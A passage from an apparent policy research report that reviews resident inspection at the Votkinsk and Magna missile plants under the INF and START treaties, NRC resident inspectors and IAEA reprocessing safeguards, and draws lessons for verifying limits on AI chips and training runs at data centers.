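One of the contractors was Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in February 1991. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, she wrote that everyone, whatever their profession, took 12-hour turns at the monitors several times a week. The 30 of them lived on about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to go out, the Soviets often refused, and escorts accompanied every outing. Sanders still enjoyed the work. Many of the medical problems she dealt with were sports injuries.

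The Soviets in Utah lived more comfortably. Their apartment complex, about eight miles from the plant, had a swimming pool and a tennis court. Local clubs and businesses invited them to speak. They could accept, again with escorts, but could not visit private homes.

Because almost every right was reciprocal, an annoyance at one site soon became an issue at the other. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah, and the American commanders flew to Magna to see for themselves. This reciprocity probably helped keep both hosts reasonable. In an AI agreement, only states with large data centers of their own could apply the same pressure.

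Inspectors were in place a month after the treaty entered into force, but their equipment took longer. During the first winter, the US Air Force made ten cargo flights to the nearest large city with furnishings and equipment, in temperatures of 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit. The inspectors moved into permanent housing in April 1989, and by June they were using the cameras, barriers and infrared sensors. They didn't begin using the X-ray machine until March 1990, about 20 months after the first patrol. Scher and Thiergart's estimate that a data center portal would take less than two years is therefore plausible, though Votkinsk took nearly that long with both governments supporting the project.

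### The CargoScan dispute

The Americans had come to Votkinsk because they worried that the Soviets might slip an SS-20 into a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, as Roland Lajoie explained in *The INF Treaty* during the treaty's first year. CargoScan, the X-ray system, was meant to detect such a missile. Until it worked, inspectors could measure every canister but see inside only eight a year. Even with a canister open, they had trouble seeing past the third stage to the second, so the Americans were also negotiating over a measuring instrument they could insert.

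Nobody had built such a machine when the two leaders signed the treaty. It needed a beam of 9 million electron volts to penetrate the railcar and canister, and the Soviets were uneasy about what else it might reveal. According to the Los Angeles Times, a powerful enough scan could show details of the rocket motor, including the composition of its fuel. The Soviets asked for test results and documents, and American officials privately called the requests reasonable.

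The 1989 memorandum limited the inspectors' image to the cylindrical part of the second stage plus a few centimeters at each end, about 3.4 meters in all. The image showed only two strips, one along the top of the missile and one along the bottom, and left out a band 1.39 meters wide down the middle. The strips were enough to show where the straight casing began to curve at each end, and so how long the stage was.

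The Soviets could check that the operators respected these limits. They attached radiation detectors to the railcar, inside and outside the agreed zone, and both sides read them after each scan. If the beam had gone outside the zone, the inspectors had to erase the image and start again. Similarly, the host of a data center could use its own sensors to confirm that the inspectors' instrument measured only the agreed quantity.

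If the scanner broke and the Americans could not repair it within four hours, the missile could leave unscanned, unless the Soviets had caused the fault. At a missile plant, that meant missing one railcar, but four hours without instruments at the reference data center would be long enough for an entire prohibited training run.

The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared the system ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to storing images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the safety arrangements. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection, but the Soviets were not satisfied.

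On March 1, a missile railcar came out. The inspectors measured it as usual and asked for a scan, which the Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to move the railcar into a heated inspection building inside the American compound while their governments talked. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that during the wait, Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and the two sides threw a foam football around. The factory faced fines for late delivery, which the Soviets put at $27,000.

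On March 9, the Soviets announced that the railcar would leave that evening and that others would follow without scans. Peterson declared that the Soviets had denied the United States its treaty rights, then ordered photographs and asked them to open the canister. They opened it, and the inspectors saw three stages by flashlight, as they would expect in an SS-25. Two more missile railcars left the same day after only manual measurement.

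The right to open canisters was thus a useful fallback, since an ordinary SS-20 has no third stage. But it could not fully replace the X-ray, because the Americans could open only eight canisters a year, and a quick look was weaker evidence against a purpose-built disguise than measuring the second stage.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments then spent five days at Votkinsk reviewing the procedures, and they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what inspectors could verify with the machine. By the end of March, the inspectors were scanning missiles.

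The Americans had lost little in practice, because every missile that left Votkinsk in the previous 20 months had also gone unscanned. The refusal mattered because it came after the Americans had declared the system ready, and opponents in Washington were already citing the delays as proof that nobody could verify the treaty. Lifflander remembered the Americans calling the incident an "ambiguity", but a 1993 presidential report to Congress listed it as a violation.

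The Soviets had accepted 30 resident Americans for well over a year before they accepted the one instrument that showed the inside of the missile. A similar delay could occur at data centers, where a host could welcome a gate team and then argue for months, partly for good reasons, about a power meter or a network tap.

### Settling the procedures

The treaty also created the Special Verification Commission, where the two governments could discuss compliance and agree on better procedures. Either side could call a meeting. The commission began work in Geneva in June 1988, and problems at the two gates took up much of its first 18 months.

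Most small problems never reached the commission, because the team leaders and their hosts met regularly on site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, other questions went from the site to the two governments and then to the commission. The commission produced an agreed statement on inspections at Votkinsk in December 1988 and the much longer memorandum a year later.

The memorandum covered details that the treaty's drafters could hardly have foreseen. The two governments dropped weighing at both plants and in return agreed to open every vehicle above the size limit. They limited the perimeter patrols' radios to a single frequency agreed in advance, set the notice required for rotating staff, and allowed up to one embassy trip a week. Either side could cancel some of these arrangements with six months' notice. The treaty did not count such measures as amendments, so the governments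 could change the routine without renegotiating the treaty. An agreement on data centers would need at least as much flexibility, because the equipment passing through the gates would change every year or two.

The commission had no power to impose a solution. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, find that such bodies work best when both governments want to avoid a political dispute. The March 1990 crisis began ten weeks after the two sides signed the memorandum, which contained several pages on how to operate CargoScan. It ended quickly because both governments still wanted the treaty to work and their experts could try things out on the machine in person.

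### What the posts found

Inspectors are not known to have caught a banned missile at either post. Baker told Congress in June 1989 that there had been no violations, and that the Soviets had moved quickly to clear up a few anomalies. By then, each side had accused the other of about half a dozen minor breaches. Most involved a stray training missile or launcher that spy satellites had found.

The 1993 presidential report was stricter and listed six Soviet violations. David Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, goes through them:

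- The Soviets had moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times when the treaty did not allow it.
- Their initial declarations contained errors.
- They had moved training launchers without notice.
- Two SS-12 missiles were still at a base that they should have left.
- Some SS-20s had stood briefly outside the boundaries of two elimination sites.
- The Soviets had refused the CargoScan images.

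Hafemeister attributes most of this to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure, and considers none of it militarily significant. Only the last item happened at a portal, and it concerned the inspection itself. A gate team at Votkinsk could not have seen the other five.

A more serious case arose in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a type of missile covered by the treaty. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviets had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said they had done so before the treaty entered into force. The United States concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and probably broken the treaty's elimination rules.

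Votkinsk had once assembled SS-23s. If the Soviet account is right, the missiles had left the country before the inspectors arrived, and even careful inspection at the gate would not have revealed them. Inspectors at a data center would also miss chips that a state had moved to an undeclared building before their post opened. A gate team therefore needs a reliable count of what existed on its first day.

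The Votkinsk team could confirm only that the large shipments it checked had the dimensions of permitted missiles, though after March 1990 it also had an X-ray image of the crucial stage. A secret SS-20 force would have needed many missiles, each of which would have had to pass the same checks. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, told the Senate that he had high but not perfect confidence in detecting a militarily meaningful force. Even with a low chance of catching any one missile, inspectors could have had a good chance of catching at least one of fifty, whereas a prohibited training run has to escape notice only once.

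The clean record does not show how well the post could detect or deter cheating. The inspectors would have found nothing if the Soviets never meant to build more SS-20s, if the post had scared them off, or if they had cheated somewhere else. There was no comparable plant without inspectors to help tell these explanations apart. Soviet documents showing that officials dropped a plan because of the Americans at the gate would be evidence of deterrence.

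The temptation to cheat was probably small. Hiding a shorter-range missile inside a longer-range one would have gained the Soviets little. Lajoie thought that Votkinsk, the one place in the country where 30 Americans were permanently stationed, "may not be the most likely" choice for cheating. Podvig and Woolf note that most experts see the treaty as a result of better relations rather than their cause. At Magna, the production line had closed before the Soviets arrived. A cap on AI training would face a harder test if the parties still badly wanted what it prohibited.

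The record also does not allow a direct comparison between resident inspectors and periodic visits. The treaty excluded missile production facilities from its short-notice inspections, so the Americans never tried occasional visits inside the Votkinsk plant. The case for a permanent post there is that a railcar crosses the gate in minutes and leaves no evidence for a later visitor to find.

### The missile that nobody was watching for

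INF monitoring ended at both plants on May 31, 2001, when the 13 years of inspection rights ran out. Americans stayed on at Votkinsk under the later START treaty, but without X-ray imaging, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*. The INF ban had no end date, but after May 2001 each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check it.

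In 2013 the United States began telling Russia that Russia had broken the ban, and in 2014 it made the accusation public. The accusation concerned the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Americans believed that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range of more than 500 kilometers, and then over shorter distances from the mobile launcher used in service. Russia denied ever testing a ground-launched cruise missile to a prohibited range.

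Even if the INF post had still been open, it would have helped little. The right to monitor portals covered plants that assembled ballistic missiles with stages resembling those of banned ones, but not cruise missile factories. The team at Votkinsk was looking only for large ballistic missiles, which it was equipped to recognize by length and diameter.

Inspectors outside the right factory would also have had trouble telling whether the 9M729 was legal. The treaty allowed cruise missiles for ships and aircraft, and allowed tests of those missiles from fixed launchers on land. The 9M729's legality depended on how far it could fly and what had launched it in tests, and an inspector cannot determine either by looking at a canister. Inspectors at the gate of a data center would have the same trouble judging what a chip is for.

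The Special Verification Commission met in November 2016 and December 2017, but this time it did not save the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, both sides raised their concerns at the first meeting but made no progress. Podvig and Woolf blame politics above all, but also the lack of agreed facts. The United States did not publicly name the missile until late 2017, and never gave Russia its evidence that the missiles in the two sets of tests were the same. In March 1990, by contrast, both sides could inspect the disputed railcar together. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on August 2.

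## The START record: continuous monitoring and its end in 2009

In January 1995 the American inspectors at Votkinsk, who had been looking for a banned missile, also began counting missiles that Russia was allowed to build. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START, later known as START I) had entered into force the month before. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, by the treaty's own counting rules, on up to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. A team tracking AI chips at a data center would have much the same task of counting permitted items.

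### Counting missiles before they scattered

Within the overall ceiling, START allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had the road-mobile SS-25, which carried one warhead, and the rail-mobile SS-24, which carried ten. Unlike a silo, a mobile launcher can move between satellite passes. American negotiators doubted that they could count mobile missiles well enough to verify a limit, and at first proposed banning them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*.

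They worried that the Soviet Union might stockpile missiles in secret, then add them quickly to its forces or use them to reload launchers during a war. The treaty therefore also limited each side to 250 spare missiles for mobile launchers.

American satellites had long photographed the assembly plants, but they could not watch continuously, and analysts had trouble telling which vehicles at a busy plant carried missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that inspectors at the gate could replace the resulting estimates with an accurate count. Every new missile had to pass them once before it was moved into the countryside, where it would be harder to track.

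This reasoning would put the resident team for AI chips at the few plants that make them. Data centers would be treated like the missile bases, which START monitored through visits. Visits were enough at the bases because an illegal missile would still be illegal a month later, but a prohibited training run may be over by then.

### Three plants

START gave the United States the right to monitor two plants in the former Soviet Union: Votkinsk in Russia and Pavlograd in Ukraine, where the SS-24 missile had been assembled. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) dates the start of monitoring at both plants to January 1995. The Americans left Pavlograd on May 31 of that year by agreement with Ukraine, and after that the United States could only make short-notice visits there.

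The United States never deployed a mobile intercontinental missile and kept its Peacekeeper missiles in silos. To persuade the Soviets to accept monitors, it nevertheless classed the Peacekeeper as mobile and offered access to the Thiokol plant at Promontory, Utah. The wording of DTRA's account suggests that Russia never set up a post there. Russia's right to do so ended on April 27, 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped making the missile. The INF inspectors at Magna left five weeks later.

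The treaty required monitoring at any plant to end within a year of the host country's notice that production had stopped. Votkinsk was still making missiles, so the American monitors stayed there.

### The gate, the fence and the team

The rules are in the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which was part of the treaty. As under the INF Treaty, the plant had a single portal for large vehicles and up to two other road exits. It could also have up to four doors for workers, none wider than a meter. The host had to block any tunnel under the fence and tell the monitors before putting up a crane within 20 meters of the monitored strip.

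Under START, the host drew the perimeter and built the fence, but could not move the perimeter until both sides had agreed on the new boundary and on how monitoring would continue during the work. At a data center campus that adds a hall every few months, the two sides would be negotiating almost constantly.

The team limit was again 30. The inspecting party could add 15 people for up to 90 days in all while it surveyed the site and installed equipment, and smaller numbers for maintenance and handovers. DTRA's monitors and contractors typically served for 3, 6 or 18 weeks at a time. They could go to any part of the perimeter strip at any time, and the host had to keep an escort at the plant around the clock to go with them.

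Under START, the host could refuse any resident monitor it found unacceptable, but it could refuse a visiting inspector only if that person had been indicted for or convicted of a crime, or had been expelled before. Some caution about residents is understandable, since they have time to make contacts and learn a site's routines. At an AI data center, though, a host could use such a rule to keep out the people who best understood the equipment.

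The State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists what the teams could install, including an alarm that went off if someone disturbed the fence. Both governments had to agree on the fixed field of view of the portal cameras. Similar limits could make cameras in a data hall easier to accept.

### Full canisters stayed closed

The gate routine was similar to the INF one, but without the X-ray machine. Under the State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, the monitors measured the launch canister of each declared missile and read its serial number, but could not have the canister opened.

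If the host declared a canister empty, however, it had to prove this by taking off an end cap, removing whatever was inside, or letting the monitors image the contents.

The treaty's counting rule explains this. According to the State Department's *START Treaty*, a canister counted as a missile from the moment it first left the plant until the host launched the missile or removed it for elimination. Russia would have gained little by passing off an empty canister as a full one, since the canister would have counted against Russia's own limit. It had more to gain by declaring a full canister empty, and the monitors could test that claim.

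An agreement on data centers could apply this idea by counting every sealed rack as though it held the most powerful chips that fit. Inspectors would then have less need to open racks, and a host that wanted a lower count could choose to open one. The rule would help inspectors count hardware but not determine what the chips were doing.

### A serial number that followed the missile

The gate count told the United States how many new missiles existed, but not where they went. For that, both sides relied on serial numbers, which the treaty called unique identifiers. The system followed each mobile missile through its life:

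1. The monitors read the number as the missile left the plant. Missiles built before the treaty received numbers too.
2. The two governments kept the numbers in a shared database.
3. Before a deployed launcher moved to another facility with its missile, the host gave at least 24 hours' notice. It reported the arrival within 48 hours.
4. Visiting inspectors read the numbers at the bases and compared them with the list.
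5. When a missile left the force, the host destroyed it under agreed procedures, and the other side could check.

The visits depended on surprise. A team named the site it would inspect between 4 and 24 hours after landing in the country. Within an hour of being told, the host had to stop anything that might be a missile from leaving the site. It then had up to 24 hours to bring the team to a base for road-mobile missiles. Each side could make 15 visits a year to check the declared numbers, at most two of them to the same site. It could also inspect some bases after an exercise, when missiles had been out in the countryside and extra ones might have come back with them.

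Resident and periodic inspections supported each other. Visiting inspectors saw only a few bases a year, and an undeclared missile looks just like a declared one. But they carried a list of missile numbers that began at the factory gate, so a single unlisted number would have exposed an extra missile. The host knew this, so it had to keep any secret missiles away from the bases that had the crews and equipment to operate them.

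A missile that never came near a declared base would have escaped detection. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the system could not have prevented a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some extra missiles, but would have made that effort more complicated and more likely to be discovered.

For AI chips, a resident team could record serial numbers at the gate of a large site, and visitors to smaller sites could look for chips that should have been somewhere else. They would have far more chips to track than START inspectors had missiles. In the late 2000s Russia added an average of six or seven mobile missiles a year, and one American inspector called the work at Votkinsk "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect. A single entry in Epoch AI's log shows an increase of about 100,000 chips at the Abilene campus.

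### Eight years with one post

After May 2001, Russia still bore the burden of having American inspectors live outside one of its missile plants, but the United States no longer had Russian inspectors living outside one of its own.

Talks on what should follow START began in 2006. Russia wanted another detailed treaty, but with cheaper inspections and no permanent monitoring of missile plants, which it called one-sided. The George W. Bush administration wanted something much less formal. In October 2008 it offered a short binding treaty with occasional visits to some facilities, which also left out Votkinsk. Russia rejected the offer because it still wanted a full treaty.

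A year later the Obama administration and Russia signed documents closing the post. A State Department official told The Washington Times (2009) that they signed on October 20, but an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009) dates the main agreement, signed in Geneva, to October 21. The inspectors left on December 4, the day before START expired. RIA Novosti's *Russia opposes monitoring of missile plants under new deal with U.S* (2009) quotes a source close to the talks as saying that Russia had monitored no American plant since 2001 and that "plenty of other arms control measures" were available.

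The replacement treaty, New START, was not ready when START expired. The two presidents signed it in April 2010, it entered into force in February 2011, and inspections could begin 60 days later. For about 16 months, neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range missiles.

### Who conceded Votkinsk

Republicans in Congress told The Washington Times that the October agreement would cripple the American ability to check on Russia, and that the Obama administration should have tried to keep the inspectors there. According to congressional staff, Obama officials replied that they "got stuck" with a deal the Bush administration had made. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, agreed that the administration could not have reopened the deal.

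Paula DeSutter, who ran verification at the State Department under Bush, denied that there was a deal. She said she had sent Russia only a proposal. It omitted Votkinsk because the Bush team did not intend to limit the number of missiles, and so did not need to count every one that Russia built. The Obama team had decided to limit missiles as well as warheads, so she thought it should have kept the monitoring post there.

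Her account fits the record in that Russia had turned down the Bush proposal. But once one American administration had offered to give up monitoring at Votkinsk, the next was in a weak position to insist on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* says that the Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia rebuffed later American efforts to restore it. The press reports from that week conflict. RIA Novosti reported that Washington was still insisting on the post on the day the inspectors left, while officials told The Washington Times that the administration had decided not to seek an extension. The negotiators may have asked for it without success and then dropped the request, but the public record does not settle this.

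People also disagreed about how much the United States had lost. A senior Republican aide warned that Russia "could deploy hundreds of missiles" without the Americans knowing. At six or seven missiles a year, Russia would have needed about 30 years to build 200. To build them sooner, it would have had to expand production greatly, and satellites and other intelligence might well have detected that. Another aide made the better point that nobody can count mobile missiles from space. Kimball thought the loss depended on what replaced the post.

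### What New START used instead

New START limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and set no separate limit on mobile missiles. The table compares its rules with those of START, using the Congressional Research Service's account.

| Subject | START | New START |
|---|---|---|
| New mobile missiles | Up to 30 resident monitors at the plant gate | Notice at least 48 hours before a missile leaves the plant |
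| Serial numbers | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
| Short-notice visits a year | 28 | 18, of which 10 could combine two kinds of check |
| Exercises with mobile missiles | Notices and special visits | Neither |
| Spare mobile missiles | At most 250 | No separate limit |
| Flight-test data | Nearly all tests | Up to five tests a year |

The 48-hour notice gave the other side time to direct a satellite at the plant. The shared database showed where each missile was, and inspectors could check the numbers they found against it. In the treaty's first 11 months, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications. The United States carried out 16 inspections and Russia 17.

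Critics pointed to several gaps. The United States no longer had its own count of new missiles. Because it relied on Russia's list of serial numbers, it could not be sure that every number was unique. Monitors at the gate would probably have noticed a repeated number, whereas visiting inspectors would have to come across both missiles. Without notices or visits after exercises, Russia might also bring extra missiles back to a base among the declared ones. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* was subtitled "Potemkin Village Verification", meaning an impressive front with nothing behind it.

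Supporters argued that the treaty did not need all of START's checks. They said the United States knew the Russian force well after 15 years of counting, and any missile hidden before 1994 would be old and badly maintained. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's senior arms control official, conceded that there was less oversight of Votkinsk but believed the other measures would provide everything the United States needed.

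They also said, correctly, that American inspectors would visit a larger share of Russian sites because Russia had closed so many, but the gain was modest. The Congressional Research Service counts 60 sites under START and 34 under New START. By that count, the old treaty allowed 47 visits a year for every 100 sites and the new one allowed 53. The Union of Concerned Scientists' figures of about 70 and 35 sites give 40 and 51. The visits were also still only a sample, while the team at the gate had seen every missile that left the plant.

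The case for the substitution was therefore strongest in 2010, when production was slow, relations were friendly and the resident inspectors had left a good count. An AI agreement would start without such a count, while its parties were adding chips faster than ever. If the START experience is a guide, a resident team would be most useful in the first years, and visiting inspectors could take over once both sides trusted the inventory.

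### When the visits stopped

New START's inspections ended long before the treaty did. The two governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused when the United States wanted to resume them in August 2022. The State Department told Congress in January 2023 that this refusal violated the treaty. It judged that Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, but it could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed under the limit all year.

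In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications, though it promised to respect the numerical limits, and the United States later withheld its own data in response. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, nearly six years after the last inspection.

Some American specialists had wanted stronger measures even before the refusal. In *Verification After the New START Treaty* (July 2020), Smith compared the treaty with earlier practice, including the portal monitoring at Votkinsk, and argued that Russia's record of violations called for high standards.

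New START's substitutes for continuous monitoring depended on one another, and Russia could withdraw them one at a time. Notices were useful only if Russia sent them, and inspectors had to visit to check the listed serial numbers. Resident inspectors at Votkinsk might have kept counting somewhat longer, because Russia would have had to expel them, which is a more open act than declining to schedule a visit. But they too needed visas, flights and replacements, and it is hard to imagine Russia letting Americans stay at a missile plant after February 2023.

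### Scoring the treaties

*Trust but Quantify*, a 2026 paper by Wan, Miars and colleagues at Uppsala University, tries to measure how demanding such arrangements are by scoring 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. START I scored highest, at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran scored 48.82, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol, scored 18.82.

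The score combines six features of an agreement:

- the number of verification mechanisms;
- how deep the inspectors' access goes;
- whether inspections are automatic or the host can delay or reject them;
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- provisions on satellites and other national means of verification.

The first two have the most weight and the last two the least. The group chose the weights itself, and its online tool lets users adjust them and see how the ranking changes. The work came out of a two-day research event, so differences of a few points should not count for much.

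START I and New START score less than two points apart on the index, although START I had resident inspectors at a missile plant and New START had none. The INF Treaty ranks below New START, although it had two resident posts and an X-ray machine. None of the index's six features directly measures how much of the time inspectors are present, so the index can't show whether a permanent post is worth having.

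It also scores what a treaty provides for, not what inspectors detected or whether inspections took place. New START's score of 56.84 would be the same for 2011, when American teams were reading serial numbers at Russian bases, as for 2024, when no teams were doing so.

Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry more than to the danger of the weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar forces, and each had the motive and the means to demand thorough checks from the other. Votkinsk fits that explanation, because Russia's main objection to the post was that it no longer had a counterpart in the United States. The group expects deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to obtain than reports and inspections that follow a specific trigger.

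## How resident inspectors have performed elsewhere

The Americans at Votkinsk worked at the gate and never inside the plant, but other resident inspectors work inside the facilities they oversee. US government inspectors have offices at nuclear power stations and large banks, and the IAEA keeps inspectors in plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

These posts differ from the one proposed for data centers. Only the IAEA keeps someone on duty around the clock, and only the IAEA inspects on behalf of other countries. The American agencies can penalize the companies they inspect, which a rival state's inspectors could not do. The agencies also placed residents based on a site's danger or size, or on what the law required, so there is no group of similar sites to compare in which some had resident inspectors and others had only visiting inspectors.

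### Two inspectors at each nuclear plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has two resident inspectors at each operating nuclear power plant. They read the control room logs, walk through the buildings, and watch tests and repairs. Teams of specialists from the regional offices carry out inspections that need several kinds of expertise. Traditionally, a resident could stay at one plant for at most seven years, to keep them from growing too close to the staff.

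In March 2026 the commissioners voted to shrink the program. Together with other savings, the changes cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC. A second vote in April roughly halved the resources for security inspections.

The NRC is keeping its resident inspectors, and they will take over some work from the visiting teams. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the NRC dropped five of the residents' inspection procedures and moved the most important parts into others. The residents will use the hours saved to help with engineering inspections.

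The NRC evidently values its resident inspectors, but its decision isn't evidence that they find more than visiting inspectors do, because residents appeal to it partly for their lower travel and staff costs. The NRC was also acting under a new law and an executive order.

The five procedures were dropped because they had turned up few problems. Like the clean record at Votkinsk, a low count does not show whether the inspections were useful. One NRC employee defended the inspections to CNN before the vote: "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

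Future counts will be even harder to interpret because the NRC has changed how it rates findings and expects to document fewer minor ones. The total could fall even if inspectors notice just as much. A fair comparison would need the number of serious findings per hour for resident and visiting inspectors at the same plants, and it would still be imperfect because residents watch daily operations while visitors examine specialized subjects.

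### The corrosion at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and evaporated, and the acid left behind had eaten into the lid. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the water.

Two years earlier, during the refueling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector had seen a warning sign, a picture of rust and boric acid on the lid. The plant went back into operation, and the corrosion continued. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, later reproduced the picture (GAO 2004).

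The inspector had little reason to expect a disaster. In 1993 the industry concluded that severe corrosion was unlikely because someone would notice the leaks first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Anyone who accepted that reasoning could see acid deposits as a cleaning problem.

An NRC task force later judged that the corrosion had been preventable. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of its work, lists three causes. The owner had not given safety problems enough attention, the NRC had not put together information it already had, and the NRC, the owner and the industry had not followed up on experience at other reactors. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*.

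The NRC had a person in the right place, but nobody who understood what that person's observation meant acted on it, so access was not the main problem. Visiting inspectors might not have done better, since they worked for the same agency and probably shared its assumptions.

To investigate, the NRC (2002) sent a team leader and three specialists, who worked for more than three weeks with one of the plant's residents. A data center post could pair residents with specialists all the time. A resident who noticed an odd pattern of power use would send the raw measurements to specialists elsewhere, without first deciding whether the pattern was suspicious.

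### Slaughterhouses stop without an inspector

Federal meat inspectors in the United States have much more power over daily operations than resident inspectors at nuclear plants, where the reactor keeps running when the inspectors go home. Meat inspectors must examine animals before slaughter and the carcasses afterward, and a slaughterhouse may not operate its line without them. The company therefore has a strong interest in making sure that they can get to work.

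An AI agreement could similarly require the chips to stop whenever inspectors or their instruments were missing. This rule would reverse the incentive at Votkinsk, where missiles could leave unscanned if the X-ray machine broke. But it would also let the inspecting party shut down a multibillion-dollar site by withdrawing its inspectors. A host would probably insist on spare inspectors, a grace period or a neutral body that could send replacements.

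### Continuous inspection at reprocessing plants

A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium, which a state could use in a bomb with little further work. IAEA inspectors check that no plutonium goes missing. In a guide to its methods, the IAEA (1985) said inspectors need to be present, or at least available around the clock, whenever such a plant is running, because it processes large amounts of material day and night, much of the equipment is behind thick concrete, and inspectors can't be sure that no hidden pipe bypasses the measuring tanks.

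They therefore follow the plutonium by measurement. The most important measurement is of the dissolved fuel in a single tank, which gives the first good reading of how much plutonium has entered the process. Inspectors watch the operator calibrate the tank, measure the volume and take samples.

The margin for error is small. The IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, enough that a state might be able to make a bomb. A plant that reprocesses 200 tonnes of fuel a year handles about two tonnes of plutonium, so a significant quantity is about 0.4 percent of the plutonium it handles in a year.

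IAEA inspectors look for anomalies such as mismatched records, broken seals or unexplained movements, because the agency considers it unrealistic to expect them to see someone divert plutonium. Most anomalies turn out to be mistakes, and inspectors follow up on each one before drawing a conclusion.

The table shows how much inspection the IAEA planned for different plants in 1985. The comparison is rough, because a short visit to change a camera's film can count as a full day.

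| Type of plant | Inspector-days a year | Pattern of inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing, 200 tonnes of fuel a year | About 850 | Continuous while the plant runs, frequent visits during shutdowns |
| Fuel fabrication using plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Up to 600 | One or two visits a month and two to four full inventories a year |
| Centrifuge enrichment | About 116 | Up to 23 visits, 12 of them unannounced |
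| Fuel fabrication using low-enriched uranium | 70 to 80 | About a dozen visits |

The reprocessing plan set aside 750 inspector-days for 250 days of operation, or three eight-hour shifts a day. "Continuous" inspection could therefore mean one person on duty at a time. One person at a data center might be able to check instruments and respond to alarms, but could not watch 550 racks.

### What inspectors learned by staying

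IAEA inspectors first lived beside a reprocessing plant in 1969, at West Valley, New York. According to *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009), they stayed while the plant processed two batches of fuel, and came in for the important measurements. They mostly watched the operator's staff and copied readings from the operator's instruments. This gave them little independent evidence, and the main lesson was that inspectors needed more measurements of their own.

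West Valley also had a resident inspector from the US Atomic Energy Commission, the regulator at the time. The commission owned much of the fuel, so the inspector both enforced the rules and looked after the commission's interests as a customer.

Inspectors benefited more from living near a small plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany, which ran from 1971 to 1990. They were on duty or on call at all hours, and they learned which activities were routine and which to ask about. Pens recorded what was happening in the tanks on moving strips of paper, so an inspector could see at a glance what the plant was doing. The inspectors also copied data from 25 tanks, which several times helped resolve a discrepancy or confirm the operator's declarations.

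The IAEA realized that the Karlsruhe operator was filtering samples before analyzing them, so nobody was measuring the plutonium in the undissolved particles. Resident inspectors are well placed to notice such a practice, although a visiting inspector who watched someone prepare a sample could have noticed it too.

Ehinger and Johnson consider the old plant easier to understand than modern ones, where inspectors have to search digital databases. A data center would be even harder to understand, and residents would learn less by walking around than the Karlsruhe inspectors did. They would learn more from reading job schedules and maintenance logs and talking to technicians, if the host allowed any of this.

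The larger Tokai plant in Japan began operating under continuous inspection in 1978, but nine years later an improvement plan concluded that the IAEA did not understand the plant's operations well enough (Johnson and Ehinger 2010, *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*). Part of the problem was the plant's design, in which the IAEA had had almost no say. Early attempts to add inspection equipment afterward were inadequate or useless.

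The IAEA started earlier at Rokkasho, a Japanese plant designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of fuel a year, about eight times as much as Tokai. It began preparing in 1987. Its inspectors identified nearly 100 key tanks and watched the operator calibrate the most important ones three times. They traced critical pipes before the builders sealed off rooms that would later be too radioactive to enter. Even so, they could not check everything. Work on the computer system for inspection data also started too late, when the plant was almost built, and fitting it in was costly and frustrating.

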